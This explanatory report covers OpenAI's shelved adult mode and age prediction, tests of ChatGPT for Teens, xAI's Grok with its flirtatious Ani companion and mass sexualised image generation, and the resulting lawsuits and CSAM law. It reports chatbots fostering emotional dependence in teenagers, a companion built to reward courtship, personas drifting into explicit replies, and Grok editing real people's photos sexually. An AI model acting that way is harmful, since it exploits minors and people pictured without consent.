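The idea dates from May 2024, when OpenAI published a first version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and said it was exploring whether it could responsibly let people generate erotica. Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, said that users should have as much control as the law and other people's rights allow, but she ruled out deepfakes, which are fake images of real people (Michigan Public, 2024). In February 2025, OpenAI relaxed the Model Spec to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts (Nolan, 2025).

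In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, published that September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), explained the principle of treating adults like adults. He wrote that ChatGPT should not flirt much by default, but should flirt if an adult, though not a teenager, asks it to. For teenagers, safety would come before privacy and freedom.

On 14 October 2025 Altman went further and promised "erotica for verified adults" in a post on X that Futurism quotes. The launch was due in December. Altman had not warned the staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, and the post came hours after OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on well-being. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's role as advising the company and posing questions, so the council had no power to stop the plan.

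OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it delayed again, saying it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users. Later that month it put the mode on hold indefinitely, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The mode would have offered only text at launch. A company spokesperson described the planned content as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

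In September, the mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have announced a date since. It is less clear how ChatGPT will handle an adult novelist's request for a sex scene, because shelving the mode did not necessarily end the Model Spec's allowance for erotica in appropriate contexts.

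### How ChatGPT predicts a user's age

OpenAI began introducing age prediction in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the software uses, including how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. Neither gives the weight of each signal or an error rate.

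Users who say they are under 18 go straight into the teenage setting, so age prediction matters mainly for people who claim to be adults. OpenAI says the system defaults to the teenage setting if it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. The system keeps updating its estimate, so an account can lose its adult features after months of use.

The teenage setting reduces exposure to sexual, romantic and violent role-play, graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, dangerous viral challenges, and content that promotes extreme dieting or beauty standards.

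An adult whom the software misclassifies as a minor keeps the account and receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona, an identity-checking company that Character.AI also uses, runs the check. Depending on the country, it asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a birth date or an estimated age. Once someone has verified, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. Adults who don't want software analysing their habits can therefore verify their age instead, if their account is eligible for the check.

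TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that ChatGPT had put some adults in the teenage setting, and that they thought proving their age would invade their privacy. The article does not show how many adults were misclassified.

### What a 12% error rate would mean

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's age-prediction system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 12 million of them would be misclassified.

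Both numbers come from press reports about internal tests, and the rate may have changed, since Engadget says the 12% applied "at one point". OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story, gives a lower rate of about 10%, while Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* says it exceeded 10%.

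The Next Web describes the 10% as the share of all users whom the system could misclassify, which would include adults taken for minors. If it is instead the share of minors taken for adults, there would be 10 million such minors. It is also unclear which minors the 12% covers. Suppose half of them give their true age at registration, so the system does not need to predict it. If the 12% applies only to the other half, the number of minors taken for adults falls to 6 million.

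A second check before anyone could use erotica would lower the number further. If that check wrongly passed 5% of minors, and its errors were independent of the first system's, 600,000 of the 12 million would get through both, assuming that all of them tried.

The errors are probably not independent. A 17-year-old is more likely than a 13-year-old to write like an adult and to look like one, so minors who pass the first check are more likely than other minors to pass the second. The table divides the 100 million into two equal groups, with error rates chosen to keep the averages at 12% and 5%.

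| Group | Minors | Pass age prediction | Pass the second check too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger teenagers | 50 million | 4%, or 2 million | 1% of those, or 20,000 |
| Older teenagers | 50 million | 20%, or 10 million | 9% of those, or 900,000 |
| Total | 100 million | 12 million | 920,000 |

*Illustrative figures. Only the total of 100 million minors and the average of 12% come from press reports.*

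The result is about 50% higher than the 600,000. Determined teenagers would raise it further, since a teenager who lied about their birth date to get an adult account may also be willing to borrow an older brother's passport.

It is unclear whether OpenAI planned such a check for every adult. Altman had promised erotica only to "verified" adults, and a leaflet that OpenAI published in October 2025 said adults would be able to verify their age to use adult features. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* also reports that the app's code showed plans for age verification in the mode. The Next Web, however, says OpenAI's approach relied on age prediction rather than firm identity checks. If everyone had needed to pass Persona's check first, the warning that millions of minors would get erotic chats overstated the number, perhaps by a factor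 of ten or more.

OpenAI could also make age prediction stricter, but this would wrongly refuse more adults. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than a billion. If about 100 million of them are minors, roughly 900 million are adults. Suppose that the software scores every account on how adult its user seems, that the scores of minors and adults each follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the present threshold wrongly refuses 10% of adults. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold.

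| Minors taken for adults | False adults | Adults taken for minors | False minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12 million | 10% | 90 million |
| 5% | 5 million | 21% | 190 million |
| 2% | 2 million | 34% | 310 million |

*Illustrative figures, assuming 100 million minors and 900 million adults.*

In the first row, the system misclassifies 102 million of a billion users, or about 10%, so the two rates in the press could describe the same system. In the last row, 10 million fewer minors pass as adults, but 220 million more adults must prove their age with their face or a document, or accept the version for teenagers.

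This is a good reason to put the strictest check on the erotica rather than on the whole service. Adults who failed or refused the check would lose only the erotica.

### Why OpenAI shelved the mode

When OpenAI briefed its well-being council in January 2026, all eight members opposed the plan. They warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it meant to go ahead, The Decoder reports.

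Some employees doubted that erotica fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Staff had also identified risks of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and chatbots replacing real relationships. TechRadar reports that the company dismissed its head of product policy soon after she raised concerns about the mode. OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to those concerns and followed an allegation of discrimination, which she calls false.

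The Next Web reported that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with little commercial upside, and said this may have been the decisive objection. A scandal over sexual images made with Grok, a rival chatbot, had also alarmed investors. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

The engineering was also difficult. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers trained them on data that included it, the models also wrote about illegal acts, which were hard to filter out. This probably happened because training a model to write sex scenes between consenting adults also makes it more likely to write related scenes, since it has no list of permitted subjects to which a developer could add just one. A filter then has to distinguish the permitted scenes from the related ones.

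OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decided. That is reasonable, given how little evidence there is even on adults, but such research could take years. The rest of the account comes largely from unnamed insiders and does not establish which objection mattered most. OpenAI was also closing its video app, Sora, that week and concentrating on tools for work, so it may simply have been less interested in erotica than it was in October.

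### The case for letting verified adults have erotica

In October 2025, after critics attacked OpenAI's plan to allow erotica, Altman wrote that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared erotica to R-rated films, which American cinemas restrict by age (Fortune (2025)). Adults in most countries may buy an erotic novel without giving a reason. Written erotica about fictional adults involves no performers who could be exploited, and OpenAI intended to keep its ban on deepfakes.

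Refusing adults this content doesn't remove their demand for it, either. About one in five American adults has used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner, according to Brigham Young University research cited by Axios. Tracey Follows, a futurist, told Axios that if large companies withdrew, the market would open to smaller and less corporate ones. Such firms may have weaker age checks and less to lose from a scandal, so a ban by OpenAI could leave some users, including minors, less protected.

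Critics of the plan focused on minors. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban predicted that parents would not trust OpenAI's age filters, and Jenny Kim, a lawyer, accused the company of using people as guinea pigs. Checking the identity of each adult who wants erotica would address much of this criticism, though some minors would still get through.

The council's worry about dependence is harder to answer, because it concerns the adults themselves. The comparison with films fails here because a film ends after two hours and is the same for every viewer, whereas a chatbot responds to the user, can remember earlier conversations and never has to stop. Some ChatGPT users had already become attached to one model, GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in 2025, some mourned lost friendships and romances, much as Replika's users had, and almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep the old model. OpenAI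 then restored GPT-4o.

OpenAI's financial interest also complicates Altman's argument. He reportedly suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, and a company that profits from long conversations is badly placed to judge when an adult is having too many of them.

The case for adult freedom is therefore stronger for erotic fiction than for a chatbot that acts as an erotic partner. A company could let verified adults write explicit stories while training the chatbot not to declare love or ask users to stay. The distinction would be harder to maintain in long role-play, but this approach would protect much of the freedom Altman defended, with less risk of users becoming dependent.

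### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec in December 2025 and launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. It is a set of instructions, filters and features within ChatGPT, with no separate app or model. ChatGPT switches it on for anyone who gives an age of 13 to 17 or whom the age prediction system classifies as a minor.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the new rules go beyond blocking romantic and sexual role-play. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that the rules bar terms of endearment. Constantin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* (2026) reports that Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the model should not even call itself a friend.

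These rules are stricter and harder to enforce than Meta's revised guidelines, which barred romantic role-play with minors. A reviewer can easily recognise a declaration of love, but ChatGPT normally writes in a friendly way, and it is difficult to say when a warm reply begins to imply affection.

Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts about signs of suicide risk, self-harm or, since September, eating disorders. OpenAI has begun publishing test results on how its models handle sensitive subjects with teenagers.

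OpenAI had defended teenagers' access a month earlier. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. It compares keeping teenagers away from AI until adulthood to keeping an earlier generation off the internet. The statistic supports giving teenagers access to a study aid, but it doesn't show how many have formed an attachment to ChatGPT, because the same teenager can use it for both homework and company.

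### Common Sense Media's test

In October 2026 Common Sense Media published results from more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT, about half sent before the launch and half after. Most of the accounts belonged to invented users aged 13 to 17. The group rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, but the chatbot did much better in the tests on romantic and sexual content than that rating suggests.

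ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, both before and after the launch. When a tester confessed to a crush, it said it could not return the feeling. ParentsTogether Action got far worse results from Character.AI in 2025, although the two tests used different methods. Even a chatbot that refuses 100 out of 100 test requests could still fail up to about 3% of the time.

ChatGPT turned down a request for a kiss, but when a tester asked a question that a jealous girlfriend or boyfriend might ask, it answered as the tester's partner. It seems to have recognised romantic wording more reliably than an implied romantic relationship, which is the same weakness that lets gradual drift get past an output filter.

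ChatGPT was about as friendly after the launch as before. The testers sent 168 prompts about friendship and development from accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most replies hardly changed. ChatGPT still named a favourite colour and described things it liked doing. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It usually sent teenagers to a trusted adult when the problem was another person, but rarely when the problem was their attachment to ChatGPT. These replies broke OpenAI's new rules, and the company seems to have changed its written policy faster than its model.

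The mixed results on self-harm and mental health account for much of the poor rating. Child psychiatrists had chosen 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource.

| Share of replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

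About six fewer prompts drew a reply with any resource, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fall in hotline referrals is more worrying. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI could have altered the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new settings may not have caused either change.

Parental alerts also failed when testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. None of the conversations triggered an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts work only after the parent's and child's accounts have been linked for about three hours, and it updated its help page to say so. Common Sense Media stood by its conclusion, saying that some of its accounts had been linked for longer. It did not say how many, so the test is weaker evidence about established accounts than about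 new ones. But a parent would be unlikely to expect a three-hour delay that OpenAI had not mentioned.

ChatGPT often suggested its tutoring mode for homework, but completed all 80 assignments when the testers declined. This is relevant to romantic content only as another example of a safeguard that a teenager can turn down.

Testers checked ChatGPT's age prediction by registering several accounts as 19-year-olds and sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, middle-school homework and lifts from parents. They eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved into the teenage setting. The model that writes the replies is evidently separate from the system that classifies accounts, so a user who tells ChatGPT their age does not necessarily change how the account is classified.

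The test used too few accounts to confirm or refute the 12% figure. The testers were adults imitating children, and their paid subscriptions may have raised the software's estimate of their age. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to choose the safer setting when in doubt, since a plain statement that the user is 13 ought to create doubt.

Common Sense Media does not habitually oppose OpenAI. The two had jointly backed a proposed Californian law on children and AI, and Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which ran the test, takes some of its funding from AI companies. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the group demanded that OpenAI restrict ChatGPT to adults until its protections work.

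Such a restriction would remove the teenagers who give their true age, but the limits on sexual role-play held for them. Teenagers who claim to be adults would stay unless OpenAI detected them. Common Sense Media says OpenAI should treat every user as a minor until they verify their age. That would stop many of these teenagers, but hundreds of millions of adults would have to show their face or a document to use ChatGPT at all.

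## Grok: a sexualised companion and an image generator

Unlike OpenAI, which shelved its erotica mode before launch, Elon Musk's AI company xAI released a sexual companion, Ani, in July 2025, in an app whose terms of service allowed users as young as 13. Ani is a flirtatious, anime-style young blonde woman. She is one of several characters in Grok, xAI's general-purpose chatbot, which is available through a mobile app, a website and X, the social network Musk also owns. X users can tag Grok's account in a post, and it replies publicly. A much larger scandal followed in the winter of 2025–26, when people used that account to make sexualised images of real people.

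### Ani's persona and affection score

IBTimes UK quoted social media posts that purportedly showed Ani's persona instructions, which included acting "crazy in love" and extremely jealous. If the posts were accurate, xAI had instructed the model to behave this way, so users did not have to prompt it to.

The app also showed an affection level at the side of the screen, which users could raise by complimenting Ani or spending time with her, according to KOCPC, a technology blog. One user complained that only courtship, not ordinary conversation, raised the level. Ani became more flirtatious as it rose. When Euronews (2025) asked Grok about the character, its answer described an adult mode with lingerie and more provocative dialogue.

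A chatbot's description of its own features is weak evidence, but later tests support much of it. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that users could raise their relationship level by doing things the companion liked, and unlock clothing for it by keeping a "streak" of regular use. The app also sent notifications inviting users to return to conversations, including sexual ones. Full access required a subscription.

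Ani's affection score gives users a reason to flirt even if they had no wish to. Conversations on Character.AI could become sexual without anyone planning it, but a teenager curious about Ani's next level had to keep courting the character to unlock more sexual content. The score is a particularly clear example of what Chen and Hiniker call a relationship-based deceptive pattern, because the character's affection is a number that rises with use of a paid product.

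### The children's mode

xAI labelled Ani as an 18+ companion, but it did little to establish who was 18. Common Sense Media tested Grok from November 2025 to January 2026 with accounts for users aged 13 to 17. The website did not ask for an age and offered every feature. The app relied on self-declaration, so a teenager who entered an adult's birth date got the adult version. Grok occasionally asked whether a user was 18, but it accepted the answer, and it did not react when testers talked about their parents or their classes.

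Teenagers who gave their true age got a restricted version with the standard chat, voice modes for stories and trivia, and one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. Paying users could also generate images. These restrictions failed too. In long conversations, Good Rudi began to reply in the adult companions' voices and with explicit content, and the image generator produced sexualised pictures even with "Kids Mode" switched on.

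Good Rudi probably failed because the characters share an underlying model and differ mainly in their instructions, which have less effect as a conversation gets longer. Common Sense Media doesn't say how many conversations went wrong or how long they took, so its results show that the restrictions could fail but not how often.

Some early users had reported that Ani remained active in the children's mode, even though the app filtered Bad Rudi, a foul-mouthed version of the panda, more strictly. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American group that campaigns against pornography, told Euronews that an employee had needed only minimal testing to get sexual replies in which Ani described itself as a child. This was one person's test for a campaign group, but it raises a separate problem from minors' access, because an adult could have received the same replies.

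### Why the app's age rating gave no warning

During Common Sense Media's tests, Apple's store rated the Grok app 13+ and Google's rated it "Teen". Both stores have higher categories for apps with frequent sexual content.

The stores base their ratings mainly on a questionnaire that the developer fills in. It asks whether the app contains material such as sexual content, violence or swearing, and how frequent or strong it is. The store's system then uses the answers to assign an age category. Apple also reviews apps before it publishes them, and either store can correct a rating.

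This works reasonably well for a game, whose scenes are the same for every player. A chatbot has no fixed content to describe. Its standard assistant may be fairly tame while one character in the same app writes erotica, but the store gives the whole app one rating. The operator can also change what a character says by rewriting its instructions on the company's own servers, without submitting a new version of the app.

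xAI's answers do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the company understated Ani's content or the questions failed to capture it. But the company knew that the app could produce such content, because its terms of service warned of "sexual situations". The same terms required a parent's permission for users aged 13 to 17. The 13+ rating therefore matched the company's rule about who could join but gave parents no idea of what Ani did.

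A wrong age rating can also make parental controls ineffective. If a parent had set a child's phone to block apps rated above 13+, it would still have allowed Grok. With a correct rating, the same setting would have blocked the app but not the website, which has no store rating.

### What the image tool allowed

By the summer of 2025, some X users were asking Grok for sexualised versions of women's photographs. The practice grew enormously after 29 December, when X offered users a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent. A user could have Grok alter a picture somebody else had posted so that the person in it appeared undressed or in a sexual pose. Grok then posted the result on X, where anyone could see and copy it. The people in the photographs had no say, and some of them were children.

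Specialist "nudification" apps already existed, but people had to look for them and then find somewhere to publish the results. X combined the tool, the supply of photographs and the audience in one place.

### How many images there were

Two organisations estimated how many sexualised images Grok generated, and their methods differ enough to explain most of the gap between their totals. The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* describes both methods. The newspaper used one AI model to find images containing women and another to classify them as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used AI-assisted analysis on a random sample.

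| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images analysed | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Dates of those images | 1–7 January | 29 December–8 January |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million in nine days | 3.0 million in eleven days |

*Both totals cover only images that Grok posted on X.*

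The Independent reports that almost two million of the images in CCDH's estimate showed women. This is close to the newspaper's deliberately conservative figure, so the estimate of the overall scale is fairly reliable.

The estimate for children is much less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of 20,000, or 0.5%. It applied that share to all of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had posted on X, which gave an estimate of 23,338. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation. The estimate is often reported as the number of images CCDH found. With only 101 cases, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

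That range does not account for mistakes in judging age. CCDH described the images as likely to show children, and judging age from a picture is as error-prone here as in a facial age check. "Sexualised" is also a wider category than CSAM. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) explains that the sample came from images Grok had posted publicly on X. It left out anything people made privately in the app or on the website, so the true number across all of Grok could be higher.

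Others often drop these qualifications when they repeat the figure. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, but 23,000 is the middle of a range, and the description of the images is not a legal finding. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) keeps the word "likely" for the minors but calls all three million images non-consensual, although a finished image doesn't show whether it started as a photograph of a real person or whether that person agreed. Even the bottom of the range would mean about 1,700 sexualised images a day that appeared to show children.

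### The company's changes and its defence

On 9 January 2026, X limited the feature to paying users. This may have discouraged casual users and made the others easier to identify, but subscribers could still make the same images. Virginia's attorney general later argued that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

On 14 January X added technical restrictions on editing pictures of real people to undress them. Common Sense Media tested Grok the next day and found that it was still relatively easy to produce revealing images of real people, even with a free account. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the standalone app also still made them. On 15 January, 29% of the images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X.

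xAI has since become part of SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence. In a statement that Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports, it called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", whether real or generated. It said that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it penalises accounts and notifies the police. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) adds that the company has brought at least three federal lawsuits against users whom it accuses of making such material.

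People who deliberately make these images are responsible for them, as the company says, and in many places they are committing a crime. But its defence is less convincing because the misuse took no unusual skill and was common. By either estimate, sexualised images made up a very large part of what Grok posted. The company could also have refused from the start to edit photographs of real people in this way, as Virginia says most of its large competitors did.

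According to Virginia's complaint, Grok's published instructions told the model to assume that users had good intentions, and not to treat certain words suggesting youth as proof that a person was under age. Assuming good intent is a poor rule for altering a stranger's photograph, because the person in it can be harmed whatever the user intended. It is sensible when someone asks a chatbot an awkward question, since refusing would often insult an honest user.

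### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act 2023. The act requires X to assess the risk that its users will encounter illegal content, to take proportionate measures against it and to remove it swiftly once X knows about it. Illegal content includes CSAM and intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom therefore needs evidence that X's precautions were inadequate, but it does not have to show that X intended anyone to make such images.

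The investigation originally covered children's access to pornography too. The 14 October 2026 update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that a fault in X's age gate had, in certain circumstances, let accounts that had not proved their age see pornographic posts. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X corrected it immediately. Ofcom set aside the part of the case about children's safety duties without making any finding, so that it could concentrate on illegal content.

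Ofcom had not reached a decision by that date. Before reaching one, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond. It can then impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to restrict access to X in Britain.

The investigation concerns X, not xAI. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the act covers services on which users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. Grok's posts on X fall into the first group. An image that somebody makes alone in the Grok app generally falls outside the act unless it is pornographic, in which case the operator must keep children from seeing it. Ofcom therefore said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone app.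 Under British law, it became an offence on 6 February to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one.

Data protection law does not have the same gap, because it applies to one-to-one chats as well as public posts, as in the Replika case in Italy. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority, opened its own investigation into whether X and xAI processed people's personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images.

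### The European Union's case and its new ban

The European Commission opened a case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act to determine whether X dealt properly with the risks of adding Grok's image features to its social network. The Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

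An EU ban on AI nudification tools, added to the AI Act, also took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce the ones it has, and argues that the Grok case is a critical test because regulators who can't act effectively on sexual images of children are unlikely to do so on content whose harm people dispute.

She has a point about enforcement, since the Commission's Digital Services Act case has been open for more than ten months. But that case is about how X managed a risk on its platform, which requires a long inquiry into what the company knew and did. The ban, which came too late for last winter's images, is directed at the tool itself, so it can also affect an app or website with no social network attached.

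### The Oregon and Virginia lawsuits

On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia filed separate but similar lawsuits against SpaceX, X and related companies under state consumer protection law. Announcing Oregon's case for the state's justice department, Duncan (2026) says in *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* that the companies promoted X and Grok as safe while failing to prevent non-consensual sexualised images, including CSAM.

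Virginia makes a similar claim and adds that X misled the public in January about its new restrictions, because users could still make the images through the standalone app and website. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and would have to prove the number at trial. The total will depend heavily on what the court counts as one violation. Ten thousand violations would cost $25 million, which is little for a company as large as SpaceX, so an order to change the product may matter more.

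As in Kentucky's case against Character.AI, these claims concern what the companies told the public, and the states still have to prove that the statements were misleading. Common Sense Media's results from the day after the January restrictions seem to support the states' case, but both complaints rely heavily on news reports, and the companies have yet to respond in court.

### Why the images drew a response and Ani did not

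No authority appears to have brought a case about Ani itself. The closest official step was the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, which covered xAI as well as Meta. The FTC asked the companies for information and did not accuse them of breaking the law.

The images showed identifiable people without their consent, and many countries already had laws against making or sharing such pictures. Ani is fictional, so the only real person in the conversation is the user. There may be no offence if that user is an adult. The harm is more serious for a 14-year-old, but in 2025 few laws covered what a companion chatbot could say to a child.

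Evidence about the images was also far easier to collect. Grok posted them in public, so researchers could estimate a total from a random sample of 20,000. Conversations with Ani are private, so outsiders can only open test accounts and report what happened. These tests don't show how many minors used the character or what it said to them.

Yet xAI's responsibility is in some ways clearer for Ani, because it designed the character to flirt, rewarded users for courting it and charged for full access. The company can say that users misused its image editor, but not that they misused Ani by flirting with it. An effective age check would also have prevented most of the harm to minors from Ani, but it would have done little to protect the people whose photographs were edited, because an adult can sexualise a child's picture.

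Ofcom has one power that might apply to Ani. In February it was considering whether to investigate xAI under the rule that services publishing pornography must use highly effective age checks. The rule applies only if some of Grok's output counts as pornographic, so it would not cover a jealous, affectionate character who keeps a 13-year-old talking without becoming explicit.

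## Child sexual abuse material: what the law forbids and how developers respond

X users had Grok sexualise photographs of real people, including children. In most countries, laws against CSAM cover such pictures. The law is less settled on images of children who do not exist and on written role-play, which makes up most of what companion chatbots produce.

### Four kinds of output

A chatbot with an image generator can depict children sexually in altered photographs of real children, realistic images of invented children, drawings, and text. The table shows how the law treats someone who makes, possesses or supplies each of these.

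| Output | US federal law | British law | EU directive of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image of a real child | Possessing and supplying are crimes, as is making with intent to distribute | All three are crimes | All three must be crimes |
| Realistic image of an invented child | All three are crimes if the image is obscene, but one appeals court protects possession at home | All three are crimes | All three must be crimes, with an optional exception for private use |
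| Drawing | As for invented children | Possessing is a crime; supplying can be | Largely left to member states |
| Text | Supplying can be a crime if the text is obscene | Supplying can be a crime if the text is obscene | Left to member states |

*The British column describes England and Wales. The table simplifies, and leaves out defences and text that gives advice on abusing children.*

Under British law, whether an image is illegal depends mainly on what it looks like. The Protection of Children Act 1978 forbids making or distributing an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that the second term means any image that appears to be a photograph, including one made by AI. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove that the child exists. The maximum sentence is ten years for making or distributing such an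 image and five for possessing one.

The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers drawings. It punishes possession of a "prohibited" pornographic image of a child with up to three years in prison. Neither act covers written stories. Prosecutors can use obscenity law against someone who publishes a story, but possessing one is generally legal unless it gives advice on abusing children.

The EU's 2011 directive sets minimum rules that each member state must put into its own law. It covers realistic images, but lets a state exempt someone who makes such an image and keeps it only for private use, provided that no real abuse material was used to make it and there is no risk of it spreading. An image made by a model trained on abuse images might not meet the first condition. Some states go further. France punishes sexual drawings of children under 15, and Estonia's ban extends to writing.

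The European Commission proposed a revised directive in February 2024, partly to cover generated material more clearly. National governments agreed their position that December. The European Parliament adopted its own in June 2025, which included a ban on using AI systems designed or adapted for child sexual abuse offences. Negotiations then began, but it is unclear whether they had produced a final text by December 2026. Member states get time to put a new directive into national law, so the 2011 definitions still matter.

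### Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition and the obscenity statute

American law on generated images depends on what justifies banning an image. In 1982 the Supreme Court allowed bans on sexual images of real children, even images that are not legally obscene, because producing them involves abusing a child. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any sexual image that "appears to be" of a minor.

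The Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* in 2002. It reasoned that the 1982 justification does not apply when no child takes part in making an image. The government had argued that abusers could use virtual images to seduce children, that the images encouraged abuse, and that prosecutors would struggle to prove which pictures were real. The Court found the link to actual abuse too indirect and held that the government may not ban lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. The ruling left in place the ban on altered pictures of identifiable children, which nobody had challenged. The Court noted that such pictures involve the interests of real children.

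Congress responded in 2003 with a statute based on obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. An image is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, is patently offensive by community standards and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The statute covers drawings and cartoons as well as realistic images, and the child shown does not have to be real. Making, receiving or distributing such an image carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and possessing one carries up to 10.

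In 2025, a federal appeals court applied the statute to drawings, rejecting Eddie Seaton's argument that he could not be guilty of receiving anime images because they showed no real child. The court held that obscene images have no constitutional protection, whether the children in them are real or fictional (*United States v. Eddie Seaton*, reproduced by Hall Approved).

### Private possession of generated images

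The 2003 statute conflicts with *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. The Court later refused to extend this protection to CSAM made with real children, but generated images may involve no real children.

The prosecution of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man arrested in 2024, has become the test case. According to The Independent, prosecutors said his devices held more than 13,000 generated images, many of them CSAM. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending such material to a child under 16. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and the government appealed.

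The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reports that the court considered itself bound by *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition*, which had already rejected all of the government's reasons for punishing such possession. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* notes that the ruling covers only home possession of images that depict no particular child. The ruling was unanimous, though Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports that one judge thought courts needed new guidance from the Supreme Court because technology had advanced.

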